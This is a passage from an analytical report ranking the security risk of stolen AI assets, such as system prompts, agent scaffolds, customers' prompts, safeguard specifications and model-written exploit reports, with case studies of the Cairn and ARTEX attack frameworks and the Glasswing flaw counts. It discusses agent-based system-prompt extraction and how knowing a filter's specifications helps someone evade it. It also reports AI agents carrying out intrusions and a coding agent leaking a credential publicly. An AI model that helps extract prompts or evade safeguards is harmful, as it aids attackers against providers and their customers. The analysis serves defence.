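It is less clear whether leaked filter rules help an attacker. Zheng and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows what a model will refuse, and which exceptions it makes, can plan a way around the rules. They measured how much text the agent could recover, but not what an attacker could do with it. Fewer than half of the recovered texts contained a rule against helping with malware or cyberattacks. The texts were incomplete, but this suggests that these refusals come mostly from training and separate filters,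 which a leaked prompt doesn't reveal. OWASP recommends enforcing important rules in separate software and keeping credentials out of the prompt.

### How much a scaffold can change

A scaffold can improve a model's results as much as new weights would. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve but that had been very hard for AI models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the ARC Prize Foundation on 3 September 2026, reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context during a long task.

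Hacking takes many steps, and a model can easily lose track of what it has already tried. Singer, Lucas and colleagues tested models on ten simulated company networks in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks* (2025). Large models that typed their own commands never completed a whole attack. When the researchers added software that turned a model's general orders into working commands, smaller models completed the attack on five of the ten networks.

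Newer models make fewer mistakes with commands than those did, so the same software would probably help them less. But AISI thought better scaffolding could improve the Astra models' results on its hardened network. Scaffolds probably matter for hacking, but it is uncertain how much they help current models.

### Cairn and ARTEX in real attacks

Attackers already have capable agent software that they didn't need to steal. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that Amazon's threat researchers found an attacker's control panel on 10 September 2026 because the attacker had left it open to the internet. The panel ran Cairn, a free, open-source framework for penetration testing (authorised break-ins that companies pay for to find their own weaknesses). The researchers could read the attacker's instructions, written in Simplified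 Chinese, and the history of the AI agents' actions.

The attacker had given Cairn the internet addresses of universities in East Asia and the goal "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents then worked with little human direction and failed for a long time. They worked on one university's server for 16 hours, taking 148 actions, without getting in. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) adds that they collected about 80 real usernames from public web pages and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of login details, without success.

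The agents eventually tried a medical imaging program called MONAI Label, which had an apparently unreported flaw. They went from examining the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, and gained full control in a later session. The operator then stepped in once, to direct the agents into a second university that ran the same software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*.

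The 11 minutes in that headline exclude nearly a day of failed attempts. Those attempts took little of the operator's time, since the agents could keep trying while he did something else. The case is good evidence that a free scaffold is enough for some real break-ins, including ones that involve a zero-day. We can't tell from it how much Cairn contributed, because nobody ran the same model against the same universities without it.

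Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document attacks that used Cairn. One of the others, Gambit Security, traced a campaign against online shops in which the attacker used Cairn with two other open-source scaffolds, Hermes and Strix. Help Net Security reports that the attacker broke into at least 27 companies and stole more than 600,000 unexpired card records.

*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports that the security company NorForge found more than 20 open Cairn panels that probably belonged to attackers. NorForge linked them to three groups seeking money, the largest of which had set up more than 1,100 attack projects. Each project is only an attempted attack, and most may have failed. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) gives a lower figure for actual victims, though still a large one for a free tool. NorForge also found open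 panels that seemed to belong to legitimate testers, whose carelessness may have put their clients at risk.

Attackers have also used a similar framework, ARTEX, to collect access tokens. In ARTEX, one agent divides a goal into smaller tasks and others carry them out. According to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, Amazon watched AI agents attack its decoy servers between 3 October and mid-November 2026. The agents looked for LiteLLM and similar programs, took the keys stored in them, tested the keys and kept the ones that worked.

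Amazon is only moderately confident that the attackers used ARTEX, and it couldn't verify every success in the agents' records. If the records are accurate, someone with a free scaffold and a small budget could steal access to a better model and use it in the next attack.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, has investigated other incidents involving ARTEX and related tools. In one, the intruder had a token with no rate or location limits and made about 400 requests for copies of databases within an hour. Cloudflare didn't confirm that the intruder got any data.

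### What a secret scaffold adds

Cairn and ARTEX are free, so a stolen scaffold helps an attacker only to the extent that it outperforms them. In the invented example from earlier, a criminal group using an open model that succeeded in 0.5% of attempts could expect ten break-ins in six weeks. If a public scaffold doubled that success rate, the group could expect twenty from the same number of attempts, and the stolen scaffold's contribution would be any break-ins beyond those twenty.

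| What the group uses with its open model | Chance per attempt | Expected successes | Gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public scaffold | 1% | 20 | None |
| A stolen scaffold that is slightly better | 1.2% | 24 | 4 |
| A stolen scaffold that is much better | 3% | 60 | 40 |

Most stolen scaffolds would probably be closer to the second row than the third. A company's coding assistant isn't designed for breaking into networks, so an attacker would have to adapt it. The most likely exceptions are the systems that AI companies and security firms have built to find flaws on a large scale. Such a system may draw on years of experience in where to look and how to tell a real flaw from a false alarm. Amazon's attacker might not have spent 16 hours on one server with a system like that.

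A stolen scaffold may also work less well for the thief, because its designers have usually tuned it to one model and part of it may depend on features that run on the provider's servers. However, its owner can't revoke it, so the thief keeps any advantage it gives until public tools become as good, which seems to be happening quickly.

The best-known leak of a commercial scaffold involved Claude Code. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published a version with an extra file that let anyone reconstruct the program's source code, roughly half a million lines. The company called the release a packaging mistake and said the file contained no customer data or credentials. People copied the code to GitHub within hours, and Anthropic's takedown requests came too late to stop it from spreading.

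The known security consequences have been modest. Criminals offered fake copies of the leaked code that installed infostealers, but they could have done the same with any program in the news. The real copies contained no weights, so anyone who wanted to use them with Claude still needed an account.

Much of what an attacker could use in the code was already available. Zheng and colleagues checked the prompts they recovered against text that other researchers had taken from the Claude Code package, which every customer installs. Google and OpenAI publish the code of their competing assistants. Anthropic's competitors probably learned more from the leak than hackers did, since the code showed how Anthropic had solved ordinary engineering problems and what it planned to release.

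Leaked source code could also endanger Claude Code's users, though this risk may take longer to appear. Programmers give the tool access to their files and let it run commands, so a flaw in it could let an attacker take over their computers. Source code makes such flaws easier to find, for honest researchers as well as criminals. This risk would exist even if the code didn't help anyone hack better.

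Companies have a better reason to hide the specifications and test sets of their safeguards. Someone who knows what a filter detects and which cases its developers checked can search for gaps without triggering alerts.

### The theft of customers' prompts

Requests pass through companies that most customers have never heard of. OpenRouter forwards each request to an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers. Some of these providers forward requests again.

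The security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts on their way to AI services. Between July and November 2026, it sent about two million prompts, each containing a web link and fake login keys for an Amazon cloud account. Each link and key appeared in only one prompt, so if somebody used one, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read and where it had gone.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that intruders had been stealing data from three inference providers for months, with the earliest breach beginning in mid-July. None of the providers knew until Dragos told them. The intruders copied bait prompts that Dragos had sent through the same systems that handle real customers' requests, so they almost certainly copied real requests too.

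In the largest case, an intruder took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, along with a couple of hundred fake keys. The provider had rejected some of these requests before they reached a model, so the intruder seems to have copied the traffic as it arrived, without needing the provider to store anything.

This is a problem for customers who rely on Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider promises not to keep prompts and answers after processing them. Intruders at the other two providers also took requests with this setting. HD Moore, who led the research, wrote that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The setting can still reduce the damage if a thief arrives later and finds no old prompts to steal.

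The intruder in the largest case wanted the keys, and within hours had tested some of them, searched the fake accounts for more secrets and tried to create new keys for Amazon's AI service. On 1 November, the intruder used ARTEX to check which of the keys still worked. Stolen prompts can thus lead to the same kind of bill as LLMjacking, even though nobody broke into the victim's own systems.

Dragos's method could detect only thieves who used a link or a key. Someone who copied source code to look for flaws, or read a company's plans, would have left no trace in the experiment. So we know that thieves look for credentials in stolen prompts, but we do not know whether others are reading the rest of the contents.

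### Which providers lost what

OpenRouter announced its response on 22 November. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it had removed three providers, notified customers who might be affected, and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's version of one model). For some endpoints, it withdrew the status only as a precaution. OpenRouter said the research had found no breach of its own systems.

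OpenRouter hasn't confirmed that the three providers it removed were the three that Dragos found intruders in. As of 1 December, it had not named the providers it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, but the names may come from OpenRouter's list of links to security notices, which covers the same three companies.

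Together AI disclosed in *Security event* (2026) that some customers' prompts from June and July had leaked. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that an AI coding agent had put a credential into public code on GitHub. The credential gave access to a private collection of prompts that Together AI had saved for software testing. Somebody downloaded the collection, which included five of Dragos's fake credentials.

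ENTER.CO reports that an attacker took over a server at Phala that was handling requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and may have stayed until 8 November. Those dates fit Dragos's largest case but don't prove that the two cases are the same. Novita reported no break-in, but a configuration mistake had sent some of its customers' requests to the Chinese company MiniMax between 28 May and 11 November. If OpenRouter did remove Novita, it removed at least one provider for something other than theft.

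### Reading prompts without breaking in

Dragos found that some people could read prompts just by selling access to a model. On one marketplace, where each customer's request goes to the seller with the lowest price, sellers switched on ordinary logging and kept what came through. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* notes that the sellers didn't have to exploit a flaw or bypass any of the marketplace's controls.

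Most of these sellers looked like individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. One stolen key came from a customer of a different service, which had been quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. So even a customer who avoids cheap resellers can have a prompt sent to one.

Some AI developers also seem to have done more with prompts than customers had agreed to. Systems at a Chinese lab that Dragos doesn't name opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of requests with settings that prohibited data collection or storage. In one case, someone posted a link from a 24-day-old prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the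 first eight characters of that link to the provider, so the person who posted it must have had a copy of the prompt.

MiniMax has given an innocent explanation for similar behaviour. It said its security monitoring had automatically extracted links from some forwarded requests, including some marked Zero Data Retention, and opened some of those links. MiniMax says it has switched this off where it has found it, and has seen no sign that anyone outside received the text of prompts or answers. Monitoring like this could explain why a lab's computers open links, but not why a link appeared in a staff chat. Dragos hasn't said which lab's staff were in that chat.

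### What prompts contain

Providers keep prompts to train models and look for misuse, among other reasons. Cybernews reports that they may store prompts for days, for months or indefinitely. The records Anthropic keeps to look for misuse of its restricted models would also be valuable to a thief.

An AI agent also sends far more than its user types. When the shipping company's programmer asks about the booking server, her assistant may send configuration files containing passwords and the addresses of internal machines. If a test reads real bookings, the assistant sends customers' names too.

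Zhou and colleagues count system prompts and tool definitions as the developer's assets and conversations as the user's data, but an intruder at the provider gets all of them. Customers can do little about this alone. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers need the provider's help to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware ones that protect against a provider.

A single breach could supply many working credentials. Suppose a provider handles a million requests a day and one in 10,000 contains a working key (an invented rate). An intruder who copied every request would get 100 keys a day. By comparison, Okta found only 24 valid keys in its whole collection of infostealer data.

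### Ranking the four by uplift

The ranking below orders the thefts by how much each would add to what an attacker can already get, from most to least. It assumes that the system prompt contains no credentials.

| Stolen asset | What an attacker has without it | What it adds | When it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' prompts | No substitute for private data | Keys, source code and details of particular targets | When each customer has changed the keys and fixed the flaws |
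| Specifications and tests of safeguards | Trial and error, which may get the account closed | A quieter search for gaps | When the developer has changed the safeguards |
| Scaffolds | Cairn, ARTEX and published coding assistants | Any advantage over these | When public scaffolds are as good |
| System prompts | The published text, or a rough version | The exact wording | Often at once, since it adds so little |

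Customers' prompts come first because they are the only one of the four that can give an attacker direct access to somebody's systems. A stolen prompt may contain a password, which an attacker can use without any AI. The damage is also hard to limit, because the provider that lost the prompts can't change its customers' passwords for them and may not know which prompts contained any.

It is debatable whether safeguard specifications should rank above scaffolds. A scaffold is more useful to an attacker who runs an open-weight model, since there are no provider's filters to get past. Someone with a stolen login for a leading closed model would gain more from knowing how the safeguards work, because in Anthropic's test they stopped every attack from an ordinary account. Specifications rank higher here because most scaffolds have good public substitutes, while a company's own list of what its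 filters miss may have none. A scaffold that finds zero-days much better than any public one would rank above specifications.

The average prompt is of very little use to an attacker. Most people ask for help with emails or homework, and a thief would have to search through millions of such requests to find a few useful ones. AI models make that search much easier, and it would be worthwhile if one of the answers described an unfixed flaw in a program that thousands of companies use.

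## What a leaked exploit report gives an attacker

An exploit report contains the result of a model's work, so someone who steals the report doesn't need the model. If the shipping company's programmer receives ten lines of code that open the booking server to outsiders, a thief who copies her email can use them the same evening from an ordinary laptop. Many reports contain much less, and some give little more than a hint.

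### From a flaw to a working attack

A report's usefulness to a thief depends on how much of the work it has already done.

| What the report contains | What the thief no longer has to do | What the thief still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| News that a program has a flaw | Guess which program is worth searching | Find the flaw, trigger it and build an attack |
| The flaw's location in the code | Search the rest of the program | Trigger the flaw and build an attack |
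| An input that triggers the flaw | Check that the flaw is real and that outside data can reach it | Turn a crash into control of the machine |
| A working attack | Build the attack and get it past the machine's defences | Find machines that have the flaw |

An OpenAI project from October 2026 gives an idea of how much work each step takes. An unreleased model searched for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and Android phones. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), one group of AI agents first narrowed the kernel's more than 40 million lines of code to the roughly 2.8 million (7%) that matter for security and that users with few permissions can reach. A second group found 2,308 possible bugs in that code within 12 hours. Other agents spent 30 hours trying to trigger the bugs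 and succeeded with 1,724. The last group built working attacks for 948 separate flaws, each of which gives an ordinary user full control of the machine.

A report that names one function of 100 lines would therefore save a thief from searching the other 2.8 million lines. An input that triggers the flaw would save the thief from investigating the quarter of leads that OpenAI's agents could not reproduce. The last step, building the exploit, used to take people weeks. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits, found that building one took a median of 22 days after the flaw was found.

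Anthropic's own reports cover most or all of this work. The company keeps a record of each flaw its models find in open-source software. *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what a record can contain, including the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it. The record also identifies the file that proves the flaw is real, which Anthropic stores separately.

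Even a complete report may not be enough for a thief to break into a machine. OpenAI's 948 attacks work only for somebody who can already run programs on the target machine, so the thief would first need another way to gain that access.

### How much a description helps a model

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues measured the value of a partial report by testing a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws, with and without their public descriptions. The agent exploited 13 of the flaws (87%) with the descriptions and one (7%) without them. Without the descriptions, it correctly guessed the type of flaw in a third of the cases but could rarely exploit it.

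GPT-3.5 and the open models in the same study exploited none of the flaws, even with the descriptions. So a description helped most when a model could build an attack but not find the flaw itself. The study tested only 15 flaws, and GPT-4 is long out of date, but the pattern probably still holds for models at that level today.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model has to write an input that crashes the flawed version of a program. At the hardest level, it gets only the program's code. Each easier level adds one more piece of information, first a description of the flaw, then a record of where the program crashed, and finally the developers' fix. An agent based on GPT-4.1 succeeded in under 4% of cases with the code alone, about 9% with a description and about 17% with everything.

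Newer models are much better at triggering a flaw from its description. The best model in the original CyberGym tests succeeded about 12% of the time when given the code and a description. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 83% for Claude Mythos Preview and 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models given a stolen one-paragraph description of a flaw would usually have failed to trigger it in 2025 but succeeded a year later.

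Newer benchmarks test whether a model can turn a crash into a working attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview performed best on two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Since Kimi K3 never gained full control through any of the known Chrome flaws, a thief who depends on an open model like it would gain little from learning where a Chrome flaw is, but a great deal from a finished attack.

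### AISLE's small models

In April 2026, the security company AISLE claimed that small, cheap models could find flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. AISLE gave the models the relevant code and asked them to look for problems. All eight recognised a serious flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. The smallest used only 3.6 billion weights at a time. AISLE concluded that the software and expertise around a model matter more than the model.

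AISLE sells a system of that kind, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The test also left out the hardest part of the job, which is locating the flaw. Mythos Preview had to search an entire operating system, whereas AISLE pointed its models to the relevant code and sometimes gave them hints about what to look for. A model that flags nearly all code as dangerous would pass such a test but be useless for searching millions of lines.

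*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, but the short post offers no measurements. Some evidence suggests that Mythos is better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says is over ten times as many as Mozilla found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

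Whoever is right about Mythos, AISLE's test suggests that a stolen report could help a thief even if it gave only the location of a flaw. AISLE in effect gave its models such a report, and even the smallest could then recognise the flaw. If that result holds for other flaws, a thief who knows the location doesn't need a leading model for much of the analysis. The location is also the easiest part of a report to leak, since it may be just a file name and a line number in the subject of an email.

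### What a stolen report is worth in money

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1.2 million at its customer prices, or $1,279 per flaw with a working attack. That average includes the cost of failed leads.

An attacker who could rent the same model would save about $1,279 by stealing one of these attacks. But the model was unreleased, so most attackers would have had to pay people to develop one. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* compares the cost with the $20,000 and $70,000 prizes that two hacking contests have paid for attacks of this type. At those prices, all 948 attacks would be worth between $19 million and $66 million.

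A thief would gain less than $66 million from the 948 exploits, because they all take over the same kind of machine. The first few are worth a lot, and the rest are mainly spares for when someone fixes those. A list covering many different programs would be more useful than a longer list for one program.

Some criminals can already make their own zero-day exploits with AI. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported what Google called the first confirmed case, an attack on the two-factor login of a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to use it against many targets, but mistakes in how they set it up probably spoiled the plan. A stolen report with a tested attack might have helped them avoid those mistakes.

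OpenAI thinks that within a few years leading models will be able to find whatever flaws a program has, and that weaker models may be able to build an attack once somebody discloses a flaw. If so, even a vague report would be dangerous in the hands of an attacker with a weaker model.

### Past thefts of reports

Hackers were stealing reports of unfixed flaws long before AI wrote any.

| Victim | What the thieves took | Did attacks follow? |
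|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2013 | A database of unfixed flaws in its products | Microsoft found no proof that any did |
| Mozilla, disclosed in 2015 | 185 private bug reports, 53 of them about severe flaws | Yes, with at least one flaw |
| US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked 2016–17 | Working attacks | Yes, around the world |
| Microsoft's security partners, 2025 (suspected) | Advance details of SharePoint flaws | Yes, but nobody has proved the leak |
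| F5, disclosed in 2025 | Source code and information about unfixed flaws | None known when F5 disclosed the theft |

Mozilla's case is the best documented. An intruder had access to its bug tracker for at least a year through the account of a trusted user, who had used the same password on another website that was breached. The intruder read reports of 53 severe flaws, 43 of which Mozilla had already fixed. Most of the other ten stayed open for a few weeks or less, but one stayed open for 335 days. Mozilla believes the intruder used one flaw to steal files from people who visited a Russian news site. It found no evidence of attacks using the others.

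Microsoft never announced the 2013 theft, but five former employees described it to Reuters in 2017. Microsoft had compared the stolen reports with later break-ins at other organisations and found that some of the same flaws were used, but it concluded that the attackers could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the former employees thought Microsoft had too little data to be sure. Their doubts apply to most thefts of this kind, since an attack looks the same whether the attacker learned of the flaw from a stolen report or found it independently.

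The NSA's loss did by far the most damage. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools, including an attack on Windows called EternalBlue. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and disrupted many British hospitals. NotPetya used EternalBlue the following month and caused damage that the US government put at $10 billion. Microsoft had released a fix for current versions of Windows in March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, so the attack did its worst damage as an n-day, against victims who had not installed the fix.

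Microsoft gives some security companies advance details of flaws so that they can protect their customers. In the two weeks before it released fixes on 8 July 2025, it told these partners about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software. Attacks began on 7 July and eventually reached more than 400 organisations. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro suspected that a partner had leaked the details. The timing fits, but the attackers could also have found the flaws themselves, or learned of them through the contest, arranged by Trend Micro, where a researcher first demonstrated them. Microsoft later stopped giving sample attack code to partners in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government.

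F5 makes equipment that directs and protects traffic to large websites. In October 2025, it disclosed that a state-backed group had been in its systems for a long time and had taken part of its source code, along with notes on flaws F5 had not yet fixed. F5 said it knew of no critical flaws among them, and it released fixes for more than 40 flaws the same day.

Attackers used at least some of the stolen material in two of these five cases and possibly in a third. Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and most of what we know comes from the companies that lost the reports. No theft of exploit reports from an AI company seems to have become public by November 2026, although AI companies and their partners now hold far more such reports than Mozilla did.

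### Project Glasswing's unfixed flaws

The largest known collection of AI-written reports comes from Anthropic. The published totals measure different things, so they range from a few hundred fixed flaws to well over 100,000 discovered ones.

Anthropic searches open-source software for flaws and publishes a ledger of the results. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the search had produced 26,153 findings by early September, of which 2,736 were on the ledger and 202 were listed there as fixed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. His next count, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), gives 37,966 findings, 7,349 ledger entries and 217 fixes by 2 November.

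Anthropic's dashboard for the same day shows more progress. The figures below come from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage | Findings on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The number of fixes is almost three times VulnCheck's. VulnCheck counted only ledger entries that Anthropic had marked as fixed, and the ledger seems incomplete. Garrity noticed the same kind of mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes. He has tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger shows as fixed. The higher number is probably closer to the truth, but even by that count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

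A different group of searchers found the 129,000 flaws that Anthropic announced in October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners verified at least that many between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source search added 5,500 by October. The 5,500 roughly matches the 6,009 in the table. The 129,000 comes from a survey of partners, who mostly search their own software. VulnCheck's counts include none of the partners' flaws, so the 217 fixes can't be used to estimate how many the partners have fixed. A company can usually repair its own code faster than a volunteer can repair a free project, but no outsider can check the partners' numbers.

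Some of the reports would be of little use to an attacker. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for moving data over the internet, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Garrity found that Claude rated the severity of 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings.

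But curl is unusually well tested, and other programs did worse. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes one that let anyone become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat without a password. Another flaw, in a security library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, let an attacker forge certificates that would have made a fake banking website look genuine. A thief who stole a list like this would need only a few of the flaws on it.

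### Who holds copies

The public ledger is safe to publish because it shows unfixed flaws only as hashes, which are short codes calculated from documents. Anthropic can later use a hash to prove what a document contained, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. The documents themselves are in many more places.

Anthropic has all the records from its open-source search, and six outside firms have reviewed 6,376 of them, about 1,060 per firm on average. Maintainers at 680 projects, many of them volunteers, have received reports. They know about 4,458 flaws that, as far as Anthropic knows, they haven't fixed, a figure found by subtracting the fixes from the reports. The outside firms may have up to 4,147 more confirmed findings that nobody has passed on through the normal review process, although maintainers already knew about some of these flaws.

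The roughly 200 Glasswing partners also have their own findings. A thief who broke into a partner would probably learn about flaws in that partner's products, as the intruders at F5 did. Someone with a login for the model, like the Discord group that reached Mythos Preview, would still have to search for flaws.

New ways of speeding up repairs also create more copies of the reports. In October, Anthropic started offering maintainers a scanner that reports possible flaws to them directly. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for all of them at once. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which takes effect in January 2027, a report that gets no response within 15 days will normally also go to an outside coordinator.

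The risk of a leak is not a good reason for Anthropic to share fewer reports. An unsent report exists in fewer copies, but the flaw stays open and someone else may find it. The most dangerous reports are probably those that reviewers have confirmed but nobody has sent yet, since they describe real flaws that the maintainers may not know about. In May, Anthropic had unsent reports on 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity.

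### Laws that require early reports to governments

Governments also receive reports of flaws. Since 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, often before a fix exists. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations abroad. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the law probably explained part of a rise in Chinese zero-day attacks. The evidence for this is circumstantial, because Chinese hackers were good at finding flaws before the law took effect.

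From September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw to the authorities within 24 hours, but only if somebody is already exploiting it. More than 50 security experts objected to a draft of the law in a 2023 open letter. They warned that the authorities would collect details of unfixed flaws in one place, where hackers could steal them, and that governments might use the flaws for spying. The final law lets the authorities delay passing on a report for security reasons.

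Supporters of early reporting point out that a government can warn organizations the manufacturer might never reach, such as hospitals and power companies. This is a strong argument when attacks have already begun, because at least one attacker knows about the flaw and defenders need to catch up. It is much weaker when only the finder knows about the flaw, because an early report then gives defenders little they can act on before there is a fix, and it creates another copy for someone to steal or misuse.

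The European rule therefore seems easier to justify than the Chinese one. But a database of flaws that attackers are already using would still be useful to a thief. Those attackers may have chosen only a few targets, and a leak would let others exploit the same flaws.

### Why so few public flaws lead to attacks

Attackers exploit very few publicly disclosed flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares disclosures with known attacks. According to Help Net Security's summary, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, while Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

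VulnCheck, which uses a wider range of sources, found a higher rate of 1.4% for the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found about the same rate, 1.3%, for flaws that researchers found with AI's help. For flaws credited to Anthropic, the count was two out of 442 by November. Garrity concludes that the danger from AI-found flaws has been "real but modest".

This is good evidence that not every new flaw leads to a disaster, but one of the AI-found flaws in Google's data shows how fast attackers can move. An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust software that companies use to give staff and suppliers remote access. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more within a week. Google also found that half of the AI-discovered flaws let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the others.

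The exploitation rate for public flaws is a poor guide to the value of secret ones. When a company publishes a flaw, it usually also publishes a fix, so the best-protected targets are often safe within days. Nobody can install a fix for a flaw that only the finder and the thief know about, so even the most careful targets, such as banks and governments, are as exposed as everyone else.

The rate is also an average across all flaws, and a thief can choose the most useful one. Someone who steals 400 reports and uses one has exploited only 0.25% of the list, but may have everything they wanted. If thieves exploited the 4,458 unfixed flaws from Anthropic's search at Google's rate, they would use about ten, or about 62 at VulnCheck's rate. Ten zero-days in popular software would be very valuable to most hacking groups.

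Attacks with secret flaws are also harder to count. Google Threat Intelligence Group said in its review of 2025 that its figures might miss some zero-day attacks and could change as more past incidents were discovered. The known cases suggest that attackers value secrecy. Google saw zero-day attacks rise from an average of eight per month in 2025 to 11 per month in 2026. In VulnCheck's data, attackers had used about 23% of the newly exploited flaws on or before the day the flaws were published, so a large share of attacks involve flaws that defenders have had no time to fix. We can't tell what share of all secret flaws attackers exploit, because we don't know how many secret flaws there are.

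### How long a stolen report stays useful

A secret flaw loses much of its value when somebody else finds and fixes it. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a collection each year. At that rate, a thief who stole 100 reports would still have about 94 secret flaws after a year.

That estimate is probably far too low now that researchers use AI to find flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to servers, have seen several cases in which one researcher found a flaw with AI and another then found it independently. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up, according to the 13 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). If defenders found and fixed 10% of the flaws on a stolen list each month (an invented rate), only 28 of the 100 would remain secret after a year.

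Others may be learning of OpenAI's Linux flaws even faster. By the time OpenAI finished its ten-day project, developers had fixed or prepared fixes for 104 flaws of the same kind and were discussing 299 more in public. Help Net Security seems to count these among OpenAI's 948, which would mean 43% were already known to others. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) for 6 November describes them as other people's bugs, in which case we can't use them to estimate how often two searchers find the same flaw.

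On Anthropic's ledger, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same as another of Anthropic's own. This weakens Garrity's argument that the jump in duplicates, from two to 1,670 between September and November, is a sign that other people are finding the flaws first. The 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them are better evidence of this, though the number is small.

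An exploit report can still help an attacker for a while after the flaw is fixed. In October, the Linux developers fixed a serious flaw, reported by an Anthropic researcher, that let an outsider take over some servers without logging in. Claude had written a working attack for it. On 31 October, about two weeks after the fix, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the companies that package Linux for customers, were still working on their own versions of it. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers with the relevant feature exposed to the internet, and saw strangers scanning for what looked like the same flaw.

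Hackaday had seen no mass attacks by early November. The people scanning could read the four-line fix, which shows where the flaw is, but they still had to work out how to exploit it. A copy of Anthropic's report would have given them a working attack.

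## How to classify assets other than weights

Anthropic's report on the Linux flaw was extremely valuable before the fix and will be worth very little once most servers have installed the fix. If a company labels such a report, its API keys and its scaffolds all "confidential", staff can't tell from the label which to guard most closely or when they can stop. Several organisations have published schemes that could help, but each leaves out some of these assets or doesn't rank them.

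### RAND's security levels for ideas

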